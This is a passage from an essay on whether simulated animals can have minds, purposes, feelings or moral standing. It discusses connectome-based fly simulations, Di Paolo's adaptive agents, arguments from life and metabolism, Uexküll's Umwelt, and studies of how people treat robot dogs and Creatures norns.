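The rewired flies answer the main worry about the sphinx, because here a scrambled brain could not do the job. But the job was smaller than it sounds. A handwritten rule compares the smell on the fly's two sides and works out which way to turn. The network supplies only a number called the valence, which measures how much more active the neurons that favour approach are than those that favour avoidance. If the valence is positive, the rule shrinks the movements of the legs on the side with the stronger smell, which turns the fly towards it. If it is negative, the rule shrinks the movements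 on the other side and the fly turns away. Unless the smell is almost equal on both sides, the legs on the affected side move at

1 − 0.8 × size of the valence

times their usual amount, with a minimum of 0.3.

| | Valence | Leg movements on the affected side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 1.41 | 0.3 | Turns sharply towards the smell |
| Random wiring | 0.11 | 0.91 | Barely turns towards it |
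| Real wiring after training (described below) | −0.33 | 0.74 | Turns away |

The researchers also replaced the valence with a constant, 1.44. In an arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body, the brain region where flies learn about smells, had reached none. With the constant, they reached all three. Rewired flies improved from an average of 0.1 sources to 2.55. For this task, then, one fixed number could replace the 4,608 neurons that the researchers had disabled. The experiment shows that the real wiring produces a strong signal to approach and that random wiring does not. As Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the wiring computes which way to turn.

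They tested the wiring more directly by stimulating 15 pathways with known roles in living flies. Seven met the criteria for success they had written down in advance. Sugar neurons activated MN9, for instance, and bitter neurons suppressed this response. Neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers a fast take-off. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input.

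Some of the failures occurred because the connectome is incomplete. In a living fly, the giant fibre activates a motor neuron partly through an electrical junction. The connectome includes only chemical synapses, so the simulated giant fibre did not activate that neuron until the researchers added a connection to stand in for the junction.

The steering neuron DNa02 met its criterion, because stimulating it increased activity on the same side. But in the simulated body this extra activity turned the fly the wrong way. In living flies, DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side. This requires ongoing activity that DNa02 can reduce, but the unstimulated network was silent. With a little background activity, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, although the effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold. Eon had avoided this problem by choosing how DNa02 should affect steering.

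### Learning to avoid a smell

Eon's fly could not form long-term memories. Minnick and colleagues gave theirs a learning rule modelled on how living flies learn to avoid smells. In a living fly, a smell activates some of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. If something unpleasant happens at the same time, dopamine weakens these cells' connections to neurons that favour approach, so the fly is less attracted to that smell in future.

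The researchers switched on a reinforcement signal while the simulated fly could smell an odour. After training, the approach neurons produced fewer spikes per step, down from 103 to 37, while the avoidance neurons stayed at about 50. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the source of the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

These flies seemed to have learned that the odour was bad, but reinforcement had almost the same effect without it, and none of those flies reached the source either. About two thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing with or without an odour, so reinforcement weakened their connections in both cases. In a living fly, an odour activates only 5–10% of these cells.

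The excess activity came mainly from one class of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, where the fly's brain first processes smells. The researchers reduced the strength of these neurons' output synapses to 15% of the original. Reinforcement then made all 20 flies avoid the source if they had smelled the odour during training, but had no such effect if they had not.

The adjustment was reasonable, although it might look ad hoc because the network learned properly only afterwards. The researchers chose the 15% to bring the Kenyon cells' activity close to that of living flies, using a rule they had fixed beforehand. There was independent reason to think the model had misrepresented these antennal-lobe neurons, because in living flies they also excite others partly through electrical synapses. But the need for an adjustment means that the wiring as originally read was not enough for this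 kind of learning.

The adjustment also affects what the learned states could be about. The adjusted network seems to meet Dretske's conditions for representation, because its Kenyon cells respond to the odour and training changes what their activity does. In the original network, the cells fired whether or not the odour was present. Even after the adjustment, the content may be no more specific than "smell here", because the arena contained only one odour and it activated all the smell receptors.

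The learned avoidance is weak evidence that anything felt bad. The researchers supplied the reinforcement signal themselves, without involving the network's own dopamine neurons, and nothing had injured the fly. Psychologists also use the word "valence" for the pleasantness of an experience, but its use here doesn't show that the network found anything pleasant.

### Comparing what happens inside

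In November 2026, researchers at Janelia Research Campus presented a virtual fly whose brain and body they had linked in more detail: each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the matching sensory neurons (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). The model combines the connectome with machine learning. When the researchers prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern like the one in living flies making similar movements. Activating these neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

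This is better evidence than a film of a walking fly, because it concerns particular neurons and what they cause. The sphinx could not have passed this test, since the worm has no neurons that correspond to the fly's descending neurons. But we can't infer from a match in one group of neurons during turns that the rest of the network behaves like a fly's.

Similar activity does not require similar wiring, either. The virtual rat that Diego Aldarondo and colleagues presented in 2024 had an ordinary artificial neural network, with nothing copied from a rat's connectome. They compared the network's activity with recordings from the brains of the rats whose movements it had learned to copy. The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the motor cortex and part of the striatum, two regions involved in movement, better than any measurement of the rats' movements did.

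A likely explanation is that both the network and the rats' brains have to work out which forces will produce a given movement. For a functionalist, this shared role matters more than whether anyone copied the wiring. In this respect the virtual rat may be more like a real rat than a poorly connected copy of a rat's brain would be. But the comparison concerns the control of movement, and a network could control movement as a rat does without having anything like a rat's hunger or fear.

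### How much detail is enough?

The Carboncopies Foundation defines an emulation as a system that reproduces all the relevant behaviours of another by recreating its internal workings at some level of detail. One of its examples is software that runs unmodified programs written for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. The software's developers can leave out the computer's casing and the heat of its chips because they know that the programs depend on the computer's instructions and their timing. Nobody yet knows which details of a fly's brain an emulation could safely leave out.

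Researchers can test which features a simulation needs by adding a missing one and seeing which abilities return, as Minnick and colleagues did with the electrical junction. The features needed will probably differ from one ability to another. Identical simplified neurons were enough for sugar to activate MN9, but steering needed background activity.

The network also tolerated some kinds of damage better than others. Flies that had lost a random 20% of the removable neurons still reached 2.5 of 3 sources on average. Removing the 1% with the most synapses left the legs almost inactive, and the flies reached none. A copy with many small, scattered errors might therefore work well, while one systematic mistake, such as the overactive antennal-lobe neurons, could ruin it.

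Andregg defended his announcement by telling Hart that uploading comes in levels. Copying does come in degrees, but by a loose enough standard the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Ranking models on a single scale also hides what they lack. A model could closely match a fly's feeding reflex and have nothing that corresponds to the fly's hunger.

Carboncopies proposes more specific tests of whether the copy's internal compass works like a living fly's, whether its responses change with its internal state in the same way, and whether it has an individual fly's memories. The memory test matters for a claim to have uploaded a particular animal. But a simulated fly could have the same kind of mind as a real fly without any real fly's memories, just as a newly hatched fly does not need another fly's memories to have a mind.

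### What the copy leaves out

The missing internal states matter especially for questions about goals. Eon's fly would presumably fail a devaluation test, because it cannot become full and would approach sugar just as readily after a large meal. Minnick's flies have no needs and do not eat. When one comes close enough to an odour source, the program just switches the source off. The norn has far fewer neurons, all invented, but its hunger changes what it does, which makes it more like an animal in this respect than either fly.

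Copying the wiring gives more support for attributing content. On a historical theory of content such as Millikan's, a copied connectome may inherit the original's history, as a copied saved game arguably does. The simulated sugar pathway has the structure that natural selection produced and still drives a feeding neuron, so it is reasonable to say that it carries a signal about sugar. The case is much weaker for the randomly rewired network.

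The sphinx shows the limits of this inheritance. The worm's motor neurons evolved to bend a worm's body, but in the sphinx their activity helps move a fly's six legs, which their history in worms cannot explain. If their activity has any content connected with walking, that content presumably comes from the training of the network that takes the activity as input.

Structural likeness is weaker evidence of feeling than it first appears. Chalmers's argument about silicon brains applies only to copies that match the original in fine detail, and none of these simulated flies comes close. The simulations also leave out hormones and most of the effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals that help hunger and arousal change how a living fly responds. These omissions matter if, as some theories hold, feeling is connected with the regulation of bodily needs.

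Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious, while Andregg takes the possibility seriously enough to want to give his fly a rich environment. The technical objections weaken the case for Andregg's view but do not prove Mineault's, because a poor copy of a fly might still have some simpler kind of experience. On Tomasik's view, even basic learning programs are slightly sentient, so these flies would be too.

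A perfect emulation would not end this disagreement, because biologists do not know whether living fruit flies feel anything. We could give a perfect copy at most the same chance of feeling as a living fly, and only by assuming that feeling depends solely on what the emulation copies. A living fly has to maintain its metabolism and can starve to death, whereas all of these simulated flies stay intact however little they eat.

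## Does an animal's mind need a living body?

A fly that goes without food for long enough dies and decays. Some philosophers and biologists think this vulnerability helps explain why animals have minds, and that a simulated animal cannot have one because it is not alive. They give three separate arguments for this view: one about purpose, one about the physical processes in living bodies, and one about what mental words mean.

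### Something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that food and danger matter to an animal because of its metabolism. An animal has to keep replacing the material it consists of and dies if it stops, whereas a stone lasts without doing anything. In the 1950s Jonas criticised scientists who had described self-guiding torpedoes as purposeful, arguing that a torpedo serves a purpose without having one of its own. Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo later built on his work.

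In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) describes how a cell stays alive. Its metabolism produces proteins and other large molecules. These fold and fit together only in the right chemical conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. It has to build that membrane too. Unlike a car, then, a cell makes its own parts. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis.

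The argument from purpose runs as follows:

- an organism has to keep producing itself or it will cease to exist, so some things are good or bad for it;
- a system has purposes of its own only if things can be good or bad for it in this way;
- a program does not produce itself, and people outside it set its goals;
- so a simulated animal has no purposes of its own.

This argument matters for intentionality because a state can be mistaken only relative to some standard. Teleosemantic theories usually base that standard on natural selection, but Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base it on self-maintenance. If a simulated animal does not maintain itself, then on their approach its states cannot be mistaken by any standard of its own, and whatever content they have comes from us. The argument also matters for affect, since nothing could be good or bad for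 such an animal.

This argument makes life necessary for a mind but not sufficient. Jaeger counts a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent, but says that this sort of agency requires no cognition or intention. Barandiaran and Moreno think a basic metabolism may be enough for an organism to have purposes, but that flexible adaptation also requires a regulatory system partly independent of the metabolism, and that complex behaviour requires a nervous system.

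### Agents that saw left as right

In a 2000 experiment, described in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo tried to make simulated agents more like organisms. The experiment drew on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea that a system can adapt by changing itself whenever something inside it becomes unstable. Di Paolo's agents were simulated robots that steered towards lights. Each of their artificial neurons had a normal range of activity, and if a neuron left that range, its connections began to change.

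Di Paolo evolved the agents to approach one light after another over a long period and to keep their neurons within range. They evolved with normal vision, and he then swapped left and right in what they saw. According to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), he modelled this on a 1962 experiment in which a person gradually adapted to spectacles that distorted vision.

At first the agents could no longer find the lights. In most cases this pushed neurons out of range, and their connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the agents adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually adapted when Di Paolo drastically changed the strength of their sensors or motors.

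A simplified agent with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose it turns left by

w × (left sensor − right sensor)

degrees, where w is the strength of a connection and a negative result means a turn to the right. At first w is 1. When there is a light on the left, the left sensor reads 8 and the right one reads 5, so the agent turns 3 degrees left, towards the light. After the swap the sensors read 5 and 8, and it turns 3 degrees right, away from the light. If neurons now leave their range, w starts to change. It might drift through 0.4 and −0.3, with the agent wandering about, until it reaches −1. The agent then turns −1 × (5 − 8) = 3 degrees left again. If its neurons are now back in range, w stops changing.

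Nobody had selected the agents for coping with inverted vision, so their recovery was not ad hoc in Dung's sense. Di Paolo does not think that they had real purposes, though an onlooker might say that they wanted to reach the light and kept trying until they found a way. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo holds that the world can be meaningful to a system only if the system is autonomous, which requires a network of processes that sustain one another. The agents' neurons did not depend on one another in this way. A simulated neuron can stay outside its range forever without harm. The experimenter chose the range, and only artificial selection had connected staying within it to approaching lights.

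If an agent's neurons had happened to stay in range after the swap, nothing would have triggered a change in its connections, and it would have gone on avoiding lights indefinitely. Nothing in the agent would have detected what we would call a failure.

Di Paolo also asks whether habits could be autonomous in their own right, since a habit can help to keep itself going. For example, each rewarding meal makes a norn more likely to eat the next time it is hungry. Norns have a modest claim to purpose if a self-sustaining habit is enough for it, even though their bodies never need rebuilding.

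### Can a program starve?

The obvious reply to Jonas is that simulated animals can have energy budgets and die, as norns do. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1999) treats metabolism as a requirement for life and distinguishes three senses of the word. Whether norns metabolize depends on which sense we use. The table applies all three to a norn, a bacterium and one of W. Grey Walter's robot tortoises, which returned to a hutch to recharge.

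| Sense of "metabolism" | Norn | Tortoise | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depending on energy to exist and act | Yes, the computer's electricity | Yes | Yes |
| Storing a supply of energy and spending it | Only a simulation of this | Arguably | Yes |
| Using energy to build and maintain a body, through exchanges that keep each other in balance | No | No | Yes |

A norn's energy is a number, and lowering it from 20 to 19 takes about as much electricity as raising it from 19 to 20. The norn also does nothing to keep its record in the computer's memory. Memory chips lose their charge and must be refreshed many times a second, but the computer does this whether or not the norn eats. The record disappears when the norn starves only because the programmers designed it to.

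A better-designed creature could avoid some of this criticism. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974. Particles move on a grid, and a catalyst turns some of them into links, which join into a chain. If the chain closes around the catalyst, it keeps the catalyst and any spare links inside. Links decay at random, and spare ones can fill the gaps. The enclosure lasts only as long as the process inside it keeps producing replacements, and no rule in the program deletes the enclosure.

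The closed chain in this model is a pattern, and when the chain breaks, the pattern in the computer really is gone. Critics can object that nothing in the model really decays, just as nothing in a simulated furnace is really hot, but in this respect the chain is more like the travelling shapes in the Game of Life than like a furnace. A simulated animal with this kind of body would have something to lose, in a way that a norn does not. Jonas's followers would have to explain why the chain's components must be material, and so would Man and Damasio, who want to build vulnerable robots.

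The premise that people set a program's goals adds less to the argument than it seems to. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd sheep for their own benefit, yet a sheepdog that herds is pursuing its own aim. Jaeger could answer that a sheepdog also has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. But the argument would then rest on self-production, and it would matter little who first wanted the dog to herd.

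### What a program might leave out

Even a simulated animal with purposes might feel nothing if feeling depends on what goes on physically in a living brain. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who wrote *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), both take this possibility seriously. The argument can be put like this:

- experience may depend on physical processes in living brains, such as metabolism, and not only on which neurons make which others fire;
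- a computer running a program need not have those processes, however accurately the program describes them;
- so a simulated animal might have no experience even if it copied the whole organisation of an animal's nervous system.

This argument is about feeling. It gives no reason to deny that a simulated fly's sugar pathway carries a signal about sugar, and it doesn't settle how closely the simulated fly's mental organisation resembles a real fly's.

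Godfrey-Smith points to the slow electrical rhythms that spread through brains and affect the cells that produce them. A program can calculate the strength of such a rhythm at every point, but the computer running it will not contain an electrical field of the same shape. Jaeger argues more generally that engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, whereas an organism has no equivalent of software that could be removed and run elsewhere.

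The connection between signalling and upkeep may also make neurons harder to replace than Chalmers's thought experiment suggests. Some neuroscientists have proposed that neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. To fire at exactly the same times, a silicon part would need either to have a metabolism or to continuously calculate what a neuron's metabolism would be doing. Chalmers can choose the calculation, because he needs only the same pattern of causes and effects. His opponents will reply that the part still lacks a metabolism, which they think is what matters.

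Functionalists suspect that life merely accompanies mind without being necessary for it. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but each also descends from the same early organisms, and hardly anyone thinks that consciousness requires that ancestry. Metabolism also doesn't vary closely with consciousness. Oak trees and people under general anaesthetic both metabolise, which shows that metabolism is not enough for experience. We can't test whether it is necessary by studying animals, because they all metabolise.

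A functionalist can also ask what metabolism does for a mind. If it matters because it changes when neurons fire, a sufficiently detailed simulation can include those changes. If it matters without affecting the firing of neurons or behaviour, it is hard to see how anyone could find out. Godfrey-Smith and Seth have a stronger argument when they say that we don't know which details a simulation can safely leave out. The fly simulations of 2026 give this some support, since leaving out electrical junctions and background activity changed what the simulated flies could do. But leaving out something that experience requires might not change a simulation's behaviour, so it could go unnoticed.

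Ron Chrisley and Aaron Sloman take a middle position in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2016). They want a theory of consciousness to explain how animals came to have it, but they deny that only biological organisms could be conscious. They leave open whether present digital technology would be enough or whether a conscious machine would have to compute partly with chemicals. If chemicals are necessary, a machine that used them might be conscious without being alive, but a norn on an ordinary computer would not be conscious.

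### A beetle with a battery

The third argument starts from language. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that it is hard to see how anyone could get the idea that a stone has sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes with a wriggling fly, to which the idea of pain seems applicable. In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Long (2010) attributes this difference to our knowledge of how flies live. We see the fly as trying to get free because we know, among other things, that flies avoid capture and search for food. Movement alone is not enough, because someone could build a metal beetle that ran on a watch battery and scuttled convincingly across a table. Long argues that once we knew what it was, its movements would give us no reason to think about pain.

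Long's argument is roughly this:

- we can literally apply words like "pain" and "hope" only to a creature whose behaviour expresses needs and interests of its own;
- only living things have needs and interests of their own;
- a simulated animal is not alive;
- so we cannot literally say that it is in pain or hopes for anything.

This is the broadest of the three arguments because its conclusion covers belief as well as feeling. Long includes animated characters such as Pinocchio, who look lively but are not alive.

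Wittgenstein may not have gone so far. He wrote that we can ascribe sensations to living human beings and to whatever behaves like them. Oswald Hanfling took this to include a machine whose behaviour was sufficiently human. Long replies that behaviour is more than movement. An actor can sob without being sad, and designers can give a robot the movements that express grief without giving it grief. Long also cites a passage in which Wittgenstein compares saying that a machine thinks to asking whether the number 3 has a colour, but admits that such remarks will not persuade people who don't share the intuition.

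Paul Ziff, whom Long discusses, held that "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction. He pointed out that its makers could have it act tired after lifting a feather. Yet if genetic engineers could breed a dog that yelped when stroked, an ordinary dog's yelps would still mean something. A yelp's meaning depends on how it fits into the rest of the creature's life.

Facts about how we use words cannot settle the question by themselves. "Computer" was once a job title, and the word now almost always refers to a machine. Calling norns hungry as readily as we call dogs hungry would not make norns feel hungry. Long's argument is stronger than Ziff's because it depends on a claim about needs. But Jonas defended the same claim, so Long's argument is only as good as the argument from purpose.

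William Lycan tested the connection between mind and life by inventing a series of characters, including Hubert and Henrietta. Scientists assemble Hubert from synthetic human cells. Long agrees that Hubert would have a mind, since he would be a living human being. An artificial origin alone therefore does not rule out a mind.

Henrietta's case is harder. A virus attacks her nervous system, and surgeons replace her neurons one by one with devices that do the same job. She notices no change and goes on writing poetry and reporting vivid experiences. Long used to think that she would stop having mental states once her brain died. He now allows that she might keep them as long as the rest of her body was alive, because she would still have a living creature's needs. But if the surgeons replaced everything, he thinks, the result might be "cold and dead inside", and its talk about food and friends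 would be out of date.

This implies that replacing her last organ, perhaps her liver, could help turn someone who cares about her friends into something that cares about nothing, with no change in what she says or does. Long could reply that she loses her mind gradually, but it is still hard to believe that caring about friends depends on having a liver made of cells. Hunger more plausibly depends on having a body that uses food, so the argument may work better for some mental states than for others.

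### The world of a tick

Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist born in Estonia in 1864, gave a different account of what living things have that machines lack. He called the world as it exists for a particular animal its *Umwelt*. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, retell his example of a tick waiting on a branch:

1. When a mammal passes, the tick detects butyric acid from its skin and lets go.
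2. The feel of hair makes the tick crawl about.
3. Warm skin makes it bore in and drink.

The mammal gives off hundreds of other stimuli, but the tick responds to none of them. Its *Umwelt* consists of three things it can notice and three things it can do. That *Umwelt* may contain no mammal, only a smell, then hair, then warmth.

Uexküll accepted that each step was a reflex with a physical cause, but he thought the reflexes belonged to a subject because the tick's parts worked together as a whole that perceived and acted. A machine follows rules that people built into it, and it cannot grow, change those rules or repair itself. He compared a watch, which someone assembles from finished parts, with a newt, which develops its parts from a single cell.

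Ziemke and Sharkey show that some artificial creatures no longer fit this description of machines. In one of Ziemke's experiments, a small wheeled robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. It could detect the boundary only while crossing it, so its response to the same stimulus had to depend on where it had been. The robot learned to do this and so, like an animal, had a history that affected what things meant for its behaviour. Other researchers evolved controllers for a robot that had to tell triangles from rectangles. Some of these controllers used only two pixels of the camera's image, a solution that a human designer would have been unlikely to choose.

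Despite these similarities, Ziemke and Sharkey doubt that such robots have an *Umwelt* in Uexküll's sense. They give the example of a robot that follows the song of a male cricket, as female crickets do to find a mate. The robot has no use for a mate. It has no "life-task", and only observers can say whether it has succeeded. Its parts also don't maintain one another, while an animal's nerves and other tissues are all made of living cells that exchange signals.

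The same doubts apply to a simulated tick, which needs only three rules. We can easily say what is in its world, or a norn's, in a functional sense. The norn's world includes food and toys, because it can notice them and act on them, but not the painted scenery, which is there only for the player. However, knowing what a creature responds to does not tell us whether anything matters to it. Emmeche, in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, argues that an *Umwelt* has a qualitative, experienced side that no purely functional description captures, and that artificial creatures do not have an *Umwelt* in the full sense. Gudwin, in a reply also titled *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, accuses Emmeche of prejudice against artificial devices. The accusation has some force if the only evidence against an experienced world is that somebody built the creature, but Ziemke and Sharkey's point about the cricket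 does not depend on that.

### Three senses of "animal"

The word "animal" has three senses in these arguments. In the biological sense, an animal is a living organism that belongs to a particular branch of the tree of life. In the psychological sense, a creature is like an animal if its perception, needs, learning and action fit together as an animal's do. In what we could call the lived sense, it is like an animal if it has an *Umwelt* of its own, in which things matter to it.

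| | Biological | Psychological | Lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | Yes | Barely, since it has no nervous system | Perhaps, since Uexküll thought even single cells perceive and act |
| Tick | Yes | Yes, in a simple form | Yes, according to Uexküll |
| Norn | No | Partly: it has drives, attention and habits | Only if something matters to it |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | No | Partly: it follows smells and can learn to avoid them, but has no needs | Less likely than for the norn, if needs are what make things matter |

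Birch objects that an emulated fly brain leaves out the rest of the fly. This objection counts most directly against calling the emulation an animal in the biological sense. Better software couldn't make it one, because a program has no animal ancestors and no cells. In the psychological sense, a simulated fly could come much closer to a real one if it had hunger, fatigue and a body that changed with them.

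Whether a simulated animal could be an animal in the lived sense depends on the arguments from purpose and physical process. A creature might have a world that matters to it even if it is biologically unlike any animal. If chemists built a living thing from scratch, with no ancestors and no DNA, it would not belong to the animal kingdom, but it might still be able to suffer.

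## Can the way people treat it settle the matter?

People usually start treating a thing as a creature with a mind without first asking whether it is alive or can suffer. Under relational criteria, the last of the five families, this treatment helps determine what the creature is or what we owe it. How much the treatment should count depends partly on what prompts it.

### Shapes and robot dogs

Very little is needed for people to treat something as having a mind. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The others described living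 beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with one of them while the other smashes up the house.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to interpret the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Because of these instructions, the result is weak evidence that people see minds spontaneously, but the agreement shows how closely such impressions follow the movements. The large triangle seemed to win the fight, for instance, because it hit more often and drove the small one backwards. When 44 other students watched the film in reverse, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

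Nobody thinks the cardboard triangle was angry. People take the question more seriously with AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. It could chase and kick a ball, and it learned from how its owner treated it. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings in online forums about AIBO. Members wrote about it as a piece of technology (75%), as lifelike (49%), as having mental states (60%) and as a social companion (59%). These categories overlap. One owner was fascinated by the technology at first and came to think of the robot as part of the family.

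Far fewer members thought that AIBO had moral standing, meaning that it mattered morally in its own right. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, give the figure as 12%. Some members felt strongly, however. After a television programme threw an AIBO in the rubbish, one of them compared this to burying puppies in a bag, as Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) report in *What is a human?*

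Melson, Kahn and colleagues studied 72 children aged 7 to 15 (*Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, 2009). Each child played for 45 minutes with AIBO, a robot dog, and for 45 minutes with a living Australian shepherd (Jarrett, *What do children make of robot dogs?*, 2009). Only 21% of the children said AIBO was alive, but 74% said it could have feelings and 83% said it could be their friend (Severson and Carlson, *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, 2010). By the study's measure, 76% of the children granted moral standing to AIBO and 86% granted it to the living dog.

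Different methods probably explain much of the gap between 12% and 76%. Forum members had to raise the subject themselves, whereas the researchers asked the children directly. Two of the five moral questions were whether it would be all right to throw AIBO away or to destroy it. As Kahn and colleagues point out, a child might also say no about an expensive computer. To avoid this problem, researchers have asked children to imagine that aliens land on an Earth with robots but no people, so nobody owns the robots or would miss them. The researchers then ask whether it would be all right for the aliens to crush the robots.

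The children may also have been pretending. A child who says that a teddy bear is sad usually knows that it isn't. Severson and Carlson regard it as an open question whether children are also pretending with robots, but they think it is less likely, because a robot's designers have already given it a personality and left the child less to invent.

These studies are about shapes and robots, and there is less evidence about animals that exist only on a screen. Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, had 120 children meet either a human-like robot or a similar virtual character, then watch someone hit it with a book. Children were more likely to think it morally wrong to hit the robot than the virtual character. If the same is true of animals, the figures for AIBO may overstate the moral standing people would give to a norn.

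### A quarrel over norns

Some people cared a great deal about norns. The Magnet's *The Norn Torturer* reprints a 1998 Wired article by Mark Frauenfelder about a player who called himself the AntiNorn. On his website, Tortured Norns, he posted pictures of norns he had beaten and starved, and let visitors download the animals. He received death threats by email. In one, the writer threatened to chain him up, beat him and starve him so that he would know how norns felt. A player called Eagle Woman collected 60 signatures for a petition to remove his site from a ring of linked *Creatures* websites. Others downloaded his norns, nursed them back to health and offered them to the public again.

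The person who wrote that threat assumed that norns suffer. Eagle Woman's petition did not depend on that assumption, because she objected that the site was emotionally abusive to children who visited it. The players who nursed the norns may have pitied them or just enjoyed a difficult task, and the AntiNorn said he liked giving bored breeders a challenge.

The AntiNorn thought that most supposedly loving players were hateful and lacked "a firm grip on reality". He evidently assumed that he was not hurting anyone, but he admitted that some of the emails he got from other norn torturers disturbed him. These attitudes could be consistent, since a person's wish to torture something can be disturbing even if the thing feels nothing.

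Nobody in Frauenfelder's article appeals to how norns work, although Grand and colleagues had published the design two years earlier. The quarrel is therefore evidence about the players, and hardly any evidence about norns. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that what a human-like robot is and what people take it to be are separate questions, and that people could credit it with too much or too little.

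### Standing that comes from living together

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think it is a mistake to settle what a thing is before deciding how to treat it. Most theories base moral standing on a property such as sentience. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that philosophers disagree about which property matters, and that nobody can look into another mind to check for it. People usually don't wait for an answer anyway. A family names a puppy, talks to it and worries about it without first investigating its consciousness. On the relational view, moral standing arises from how beings meet and live together. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a moral demand on us before we know anything else about them.

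Some facts about simulated animals clearly depend on how people relate to them. In *Beyond Pets*, Wrye (2009) uses virtual pets to argue that people make something a pet by how they treat it. If a child feeds one of two identical norns every day and nobody opens the file containing the other, only the first is a pet in this sense.

Hunger seems different, because a stray dog can be hungry whether or not anyone has met it. If a child would be heartbroken to lose a norn, that is a good reason not to delete it, and it would be just as good a reason if norns felt nothing. A relationship with a creature can therefore justify treating it well without giving it a mind.

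Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can accept this, because their claim is about moral standing, not minds. Coeckelbergh has also defended a more modest position based on Immanuel Kant's remarks about dogs. Kant thought that a man who shoots a faithful dog once it is too old to work does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity. Coeckelbergh argues that a robot could similarly have indirect standing because of the ways people relate to it. This would support a complaint against the AntiNorn without settling whether his norns suffered.

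The way people treat a creature can also affect its mind by changing what it learns. A norn whose player strokes it for eating and slaps it for hitting other norns will develop different connections from one left alone. But a functionalist would look for evidence about its mind in those connections, whether or not a player had produced them.

### Would cute animals count for more?

If moral standing depends on relations, it might go to whichever creatures are best at winning affection. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* describes how Ray, who also wrote Tierra, bred block-bodied virtual creatures for this by letting people choose which ones would reproduce, based on how beautiful or moving they found them. He also planned to evolve creatures "to love" by selecting first those that moved towards each other, then those that touched over the largest area, then those that kept moving while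 they touched. He called the intended result the appearance of affection.

People might grow more attached to a creature bred in this way than to a simulated fly with a copied brain, even if much less was going on inside it. Likewise, a robot dog in a loving home might have more standing than a living rat in a sewer, which seems backwards.

One reply is that a relation is more than fondness. For Coeckelbergh, it includes the language, habits and culture through which people live with other beings, all of which people can criticise and change. A defender can add that looking for properties to decide which animals have minds has not protected unattractive animals very well either. People have often recognised minds in their pets while doubting that the animals they ate could suffer.

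But when people criticise the treatment of farmed pigs, they usually argue that pigs suffer whether or not anybody cares about them. It is hard to explain what is wrong with a culture's relation to pigs without some such claim. Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a related objection in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, a collection edited by Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022). He argues that the relational view puts humans back at the centre, because everything depends on how they respond, and that it reintroduces properties indirectly. Players bond with norns and not with the rocks in the scenery partly because norns learn, look miserable when neglected and respond to touch.

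### If it behaves like a dog

John Danaher defends a different view, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status, whether or not anyone is fond of it. Behaviour is our main evidence about the minds of people and dogs, he reasons, so we should not demand more evidence from a robot. He does not claim that pain is nothing but behaviour.

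Danaher's argument, like Dennett's intentional stance, relies on what a creature does, but Dennett draws a conclusion about whether it has beliefs and Danaher about how to treat it. The argument gives little support for granting norns moral status, because their behaviour falls so far short of a dog's. The case might be stronger for a simulated dog that sulked, played, guarded its food and mourned a companion, but someone would still have to decide whether nuzzling a cursor is roughly equivalent to nuzzling a hand. A simulated fly that behaved exactly like a living one would gain only whatever moral status living flies have, which is disputed.

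The main criticism is that we have evidence of minds besides behaviour. Jilles Smids argues that we attribute minds because they best explain everything we know about a creature, including how it came to behave as it does. The one-line hermit crab leaves its shell just as a real crab does, but we can read the line that makes it leave. Danaher can reply that facts about nerves and origins count as evidence only because people first learned from behaviour which of them go with pain. But once we have learned which ones do, it would be strange to ignore them. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient is an actor rehearsing a scene does not treat the groans as evidence of pain.

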